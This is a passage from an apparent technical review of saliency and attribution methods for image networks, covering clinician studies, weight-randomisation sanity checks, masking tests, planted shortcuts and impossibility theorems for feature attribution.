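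The benefit may also depend on the clinician's experience and the form of the explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites Gaube and colleagues, who found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. It also cites Prinster and colleagues, who found that radiologists became more accurate with local explanations of image features than with global explanations based on typical examples. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies and found a different pattern. Several of the studies linked explanations based on examples or concepts to better decisions, while attribution maps more often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI and had less clear effects on their decisions.

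Clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% considered it important that AI explains its diagnosis, yet half trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists found maps of muscle scans too broad and often in the wrong place, and five of them fully distrusted the network. However, an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues found that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still follow it.

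## Testing whether an explanation reflects the network

A plausible map may not reflect how the network works, and researchers rarely know the correct map in advance. They therefore test explanations indirectly, for example by scrambling the network's weights, hiding parts of the image or planting a shortcut in the training data.

### Randomising the weights

If a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that replaces the weights layer by layer. Arun and colleagues later used this test on chest X-ray classifiers. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of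 a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed when the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

For integrated gradients, and for the simpler method of multiplying each pixel by its gradient, the result depended on whether the signs of the scores were kept. For example, an image of four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1), might have a gradient of (2, −1, 1, 1) in the trained network and (−1, 3, 1, −1) in a random one. Multiplying pixel by pixel gives (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, −1). The correlation between these maps is 0, but the correlation between their absolute values is 1, because black pixels score zero whatever the weights are. Similarly, the outline of a bird in a photograph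 remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the signed correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to detectors. An auto-encoder has no labels to shuffle, so only weight randomisation carries over directly. It could be applied, for instance, to the VAE attention maps that correlated at 0.98 with a plain average of early feature maps.

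### The noise and variance scores for embeddings

Bertolini and colleagues developed a related test for embeddings. They compute the merged attribution map $A$ for a real image $x$ and for an image of random pixels, scale both maps to lie between 0 and 1, and average the absolute difference over the $d$ positions:

$$N(x) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \big| A_i(x) - A_i(x_{\text{noise}}) \big|$$

For the maps (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.4, 1, 0, 0.6), this noise score is 0.425. The idea is that an informative embedding should depend on a photograph differently from how it depends on noise. The score between two noise images serves as a comparison.

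They computed the score at every layer of a trained and an untrained ResNet-18. With plain gradients, the two networks' scores differed clearly even in early layers. With activations multiplied by gradients, the scores were almost the same in early layers and differed only deeper in the network. The bird problem recurs inside the network because early activations still resemble the image. Grad-CAM separated the networks only in the very deep layers, where people normally use it.

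Bertolini and colleagues then randomised single layers of the trained network and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the average noise score and classification accuracy. However, eight of the twelve networks they list had an accuracy below 2%. A score that ranked the other four correctly and these eight at random would reach a correlation of about 0.7 on average. The result suggests that the score can separate badly damaged networks from the rest, but is weaker evidence that the score can rank good ones.

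They also tested an auto-encoder for MNIST with 32 latent units. The noise score fell as they added more noise to the digits (rank correlation 0.988). Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the score compares each digit with a noise image, and a noisier digit is more like that image.

Their variance score measures how much the maps of different units differ. If $A_i^j$ is the score of pixel $i$ in the map of unit $j$, it is

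$$V(x) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}_j\, A_i^j(x)$$

With map values between 0 and 1, the maximum score is ¼. ResNet-18 and Inception v3 scored close to that, whether trained or not. AlexNet, whose embedding has 9,216 numbers, scored much lower after training than before, which Bertolini and colleagues interpret as redundancy.

The maximum does not mean that the maps are separate, though, because it requires every pixel to be fully on in half of the maps and off in the other half. If ten units each highlighted a different tenth of the image, the variance would be only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The experiment with disentangled VAEs also casts doubt on separate maps as a goal.

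Adding either score to the training of an MNIST auto-encoder slightly improved a classifier that used its latent code. With three latent units, the noise score raised accuracy from 93.7% to as much as 95.1%. With ten units, accuracy rose from 97.7% to at most 98.0%. The scores may help to train embeddings, but these results do not show that the maps behind the scores are faithful.

### What a randomisation test can prove

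Randomisation and masking tests can rank methods in nearly opposite orders. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation scored clearly better than the gradient and integrated gradients on this masking test, although guided backpropagation does poorly on randomisation tests.

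The randomisation test favours methods that produce noisy maps. It compares maps by structural similarity, which depends on how strongly they vary together. Two maps of pure noise are unrelated, so their similarity is close to zero and the method that produced them seems highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are partly noise-like, which improves their result without showing that they are more sensitive to the weights.

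Another reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the grass out both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose ten activations have the value 10 and ten others have the value 1, and the next layer gives them random weights with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In a ResNet-34, where skip connections carry activations past the randomised layer, the class scores after randomising one layer still correlated strongly with the originals, so a faithful map of that network should not change much either.

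Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and similar maps would then be correct. They designed tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation also passed, is consistent with this objection.

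These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on the network's weights. It may still be uninformative for an ordinary photograph of one object, because its map may look the same for an untrained network. Neither group of critics rejects the requirement that an explanation must depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld agree with it, but consider it too weak to choose between methods. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

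Even that yes-or-no result can depend on how researchers compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a vision transformer and found that its built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Maps without negative values can easily produce this pattern. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although their rankings are reversed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a different conflict for a version of relevance propagation. With the last three layers of VGG16 randomised, the rank correlation was still about 1.00, but structural similarity had dropped to roughly 0.5. It makes sense to report several measures, including one for the top-ranked pixels.

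Randomising the whole network avoids the problem of intact lower layers, but it can make explanation maps constant. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), this happened to two of the methods because the output of a fully random ResNet-50 no longer depended on the image regions they use. The paper counts a constant map as having zero similarity to the original, which is reasonable but means that the result partly reflects a convention.

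Some recent studies also randomise the input. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) shuffles an image's pixels and checks that the map changes. A method that copied the image would pass, so the test is useful only alongside weight randomisation.

The weight randomisation test is also easy to pass. A picture that displayed the network's first 784 weights as shades of grey would pass, but it would explain nothing about any image. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (Tan, 2023) makes the same general point and proposes an additional test, in which an auto-encoder learns to predict the explanation map from the image. The auto-encoder cannot learn erratic maps. Tan tried this with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of an image. The learnability score rose from 0.103 with 10 copies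 to 0.553 with 500. Identical maps for every image would be easy to learn, so Tan also checks that maps differ more between classes than within them. An edge detector would probably satisfy both conditions, so the test measures consistency rather than faithfulness.

### Masking tests on codes

Masking tests use the trained network as it is, but the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose an auto-encoder has a single latent unit and was trained only on two-pixel images in which both pixels are equal. The table shows three possible encoders.

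| Latent unit | Code of (1, 1) | Code after hiding pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $6x_1 - 5x_2$ | 1 | 6 |

All three encoders give the same code for every normal image, yet hiding the second pixel has no effect on the first encoder and a very large effect on the third. The masking test measures a real difference in how the encoders respond to the image (1, 0), but that image never occurs in the data. Replacing pixels with a blurred copy makes such images less strange but doesn't guarantee that they are realistic.

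Researchers also often score a method by the quantity it explains. For the earlier encoder with the code $(x_1 + x_3,\; x_2 - x_3)$ and the image (0, 2, 1), the label-free map, which explains the inner product with the original code (1, 1), gave pixel 3 a score of zero.

| Hidden pixel | New code | Inner product with (1, 1) | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
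| Pixel 3 | (0, 2) | 2 | 1.41 |

A masking test that records the inner product would confirm the map, because hiding pixel 3 does not change that value. Measuring the distance instead shows that the map missed a pixel that affects the code. For an auto-encoder, decoding the new code would also help show what has changed in the reconstruction.

Lin and colleagues used both kinds of measure for COCOA. It was best for every dataset, encoder and attribution method when they scored the maps by the contrastive similarity that COCOA explains, but not in every comparison when they used the class probability from a separate classifier. The second measure is more convincing, although the classifier still receives codes of partly blurred images.

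Remove and retrain is a common way to avoid testing a network on masked images unlike those it was trained on. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, the procedure removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images, trains a new classifier on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new classifier has been trained on masked images, but it is not the network that the maps explain, so a faithful map can appear to fail. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map ranks the first pixel highest, but after that pixel is removed, the new classifier can use the second and lose no accuracy.

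Retraining is even harder to interpret for a single latent unit, because the new auto-encoder may have no unit that corresponds to the one the map explained.

Images that contain two classes are a better test of whether a map explains one particular class. *What Helps---and What Hurts* repeated its patch removal test on such images from PASCAL VOC. The score of attention rollout, whose map is the same for every class, fell from 0.269 on ImageNet to 0.148, while BiCAM's rose from 0.382 to 0.463.

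### When methods disagree

If two methods produce different maps for the same prediction, a masking test may not show which is better. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the stop that each method ranked highest altered the network's decision about equally often, with rates differing by at most 0.02. All three methods could find an influential stop, but they differed on which kind of feature mattered most.

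Strong mathematical properties do not prove that an explanation reflects the network either. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods based on axioms, such as integrated gradients, score relatively low in masking tests. Completeness, one of these axioms, concerns the whole change in the network's output from the baseline, whereas a masking test measures the effect of removing a few pixels.

Some disagreement between explanations is unavoidable if the data allow several equally good networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked core argument, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose two pixels always have the same value. Of two equally accurate networks, one may use the first pixel and the other the second. A faithful ranking must differ between these networks, so it is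 not stable, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them. Leaving the two pixels unranked avoids the contradiction but makes the ranking incomplete. Averaging the maps of many networks can make an explanation more stable, but the result no longer describes the particular network that a hospital or company uses.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can test an explanation against a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every training image from the youngest group. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had assigned to other groups. They classed the network as using the shortcut if more than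 85% of these predictions changed to the youngest group, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

The table compares maps by structural similarity. Adebayo and colleagues consider values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak and values above 0.75 high.

| Method | Shortcut network, tagged image: map and tag | Untagged image: maps of shortcut and normal networks | Normal network, tagged image: map and tag |
|---|---|---|---|
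| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The first column shows that the maps find the tag fairly well if the user already suspects it and chooses a tagged image. The last column shows that the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. Guided backpropagation found the tag best but also produced the most false alarms. A highlighted marker is therefore a reason to change the marker and rerun the network, as DeGrave and colleagues did, but it does not prove that the network uses a shortcut.

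The middle column represents a user who does not know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. For most methods, the maps of the two networks were only weakly similar, so the shortcut may have changed them. But we would need to compare this with the similarity between two normal networks to know how much of the difference came from the shortcut. A map of an untagged image also cannot highlight the tag. The methods did worse with a blurred background, which they could not reliably detect even when the researchers knew about it.

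A study with 200 participants tested whether people would notice that a classifier relied on a shortcut. Participants saw a dog breed classifier's predictions, some with explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. When it had a shortcut, participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave it a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad maps and fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that someone has named in advance.

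*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Much depends on what "detecting" means, because researchers can compare networks with and without the shortcut and look for any systematic difference in the explanations. A user usually has one network and has to recognise from its maps alone that something is wrong.

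### What attributions cannot predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two common inferences from pixel scores are unreliable for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. The first is that a positive score is a sign that brightening the pixel would raise the output, and the second is that a score of zero is a sign that the pixel has no effect. Linear here means that if the target function is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's score depends only on its own function and baseline.

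One pixel is enough to see why. Suppose its value is 1 and the baseline is 0. Consider three target functions:

| Function below 0.8 | Function from 0.8 upwards | Attribution | Effect of brightening the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | 1 | Output rises |
| $1.5x$ | $2 - x$ | 1 | Output falls |
| $3.5x - 2$ | $x$ | 3 | Output rises |

If an image has only one pixel, completeness means that the pixel's attribution must equal the difference between the function's outputs at 1 and 0. The first two functions therefore have the same attribution, even though brightening the pixel has opposite effects on their outputs. The first and third functions behave identically near the image but have different attributions because they differ far from it. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels.

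The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user cares about, and the possible networks must be varied enough to include functions like these. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy the second condition. (A black pixel with a black baseline violates the first, but its score is zero whatever its effect.)

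Now take any rule that uses only the attributions to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as a rising and a falling output. Let its specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision for any network of the first kind, and its sensitivity the same for the second kind. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves ½ for both, so no rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing. This limit applies to the worst case, and real networks might be regular enough for the attributions to be useful anyway. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, every method they tested, including plain gradients, was close to guessing. On tabular data, gradients were sometimes much better than guessing. The image experiments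 changed individual pixels, so they do not show how well the methods predict the effect of changing a whole region.

Despite the theorem, gradients correctly predict the effect of a sufficiently small change, and all the methods work for linear models. The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM and RISE because they are not complete, but this does not make their predictions reliable. Integrated gradients remain a valid way to divide the total change from the baseline, but it is a mistake to treat that division as a forecast.

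The most direct solution is to make the change and run the network again. Suppose the output can change no faster than the pixel, and we want to detect a change of at least 0.01 in the output when the pixel changes by up to 0.05. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random trials detect such an effect with probability at least $1 - 0.6^n$, so five trials give about 92%. For ten pixels that can change together, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Running an encoder usually takes little compute, so this is practical for a specific question, such as whether removing a scratch changes latent unit 3. The objection that altered images are unfamiliar is also weaker here, because the user is asking about the altered image itself.

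### Manipulated explanations

These tests generally assume that nobody has tried to influence the explanation. The 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites two groups that deliberately manipulated explanations. It is generally possible to alter an explanation substantially without changing the prediction. A convincing map from a developer who wants approval for a network is therefore weak evidence on its own. An auditor needs access to the network to compute the explanations independently and check them against changes to the input.
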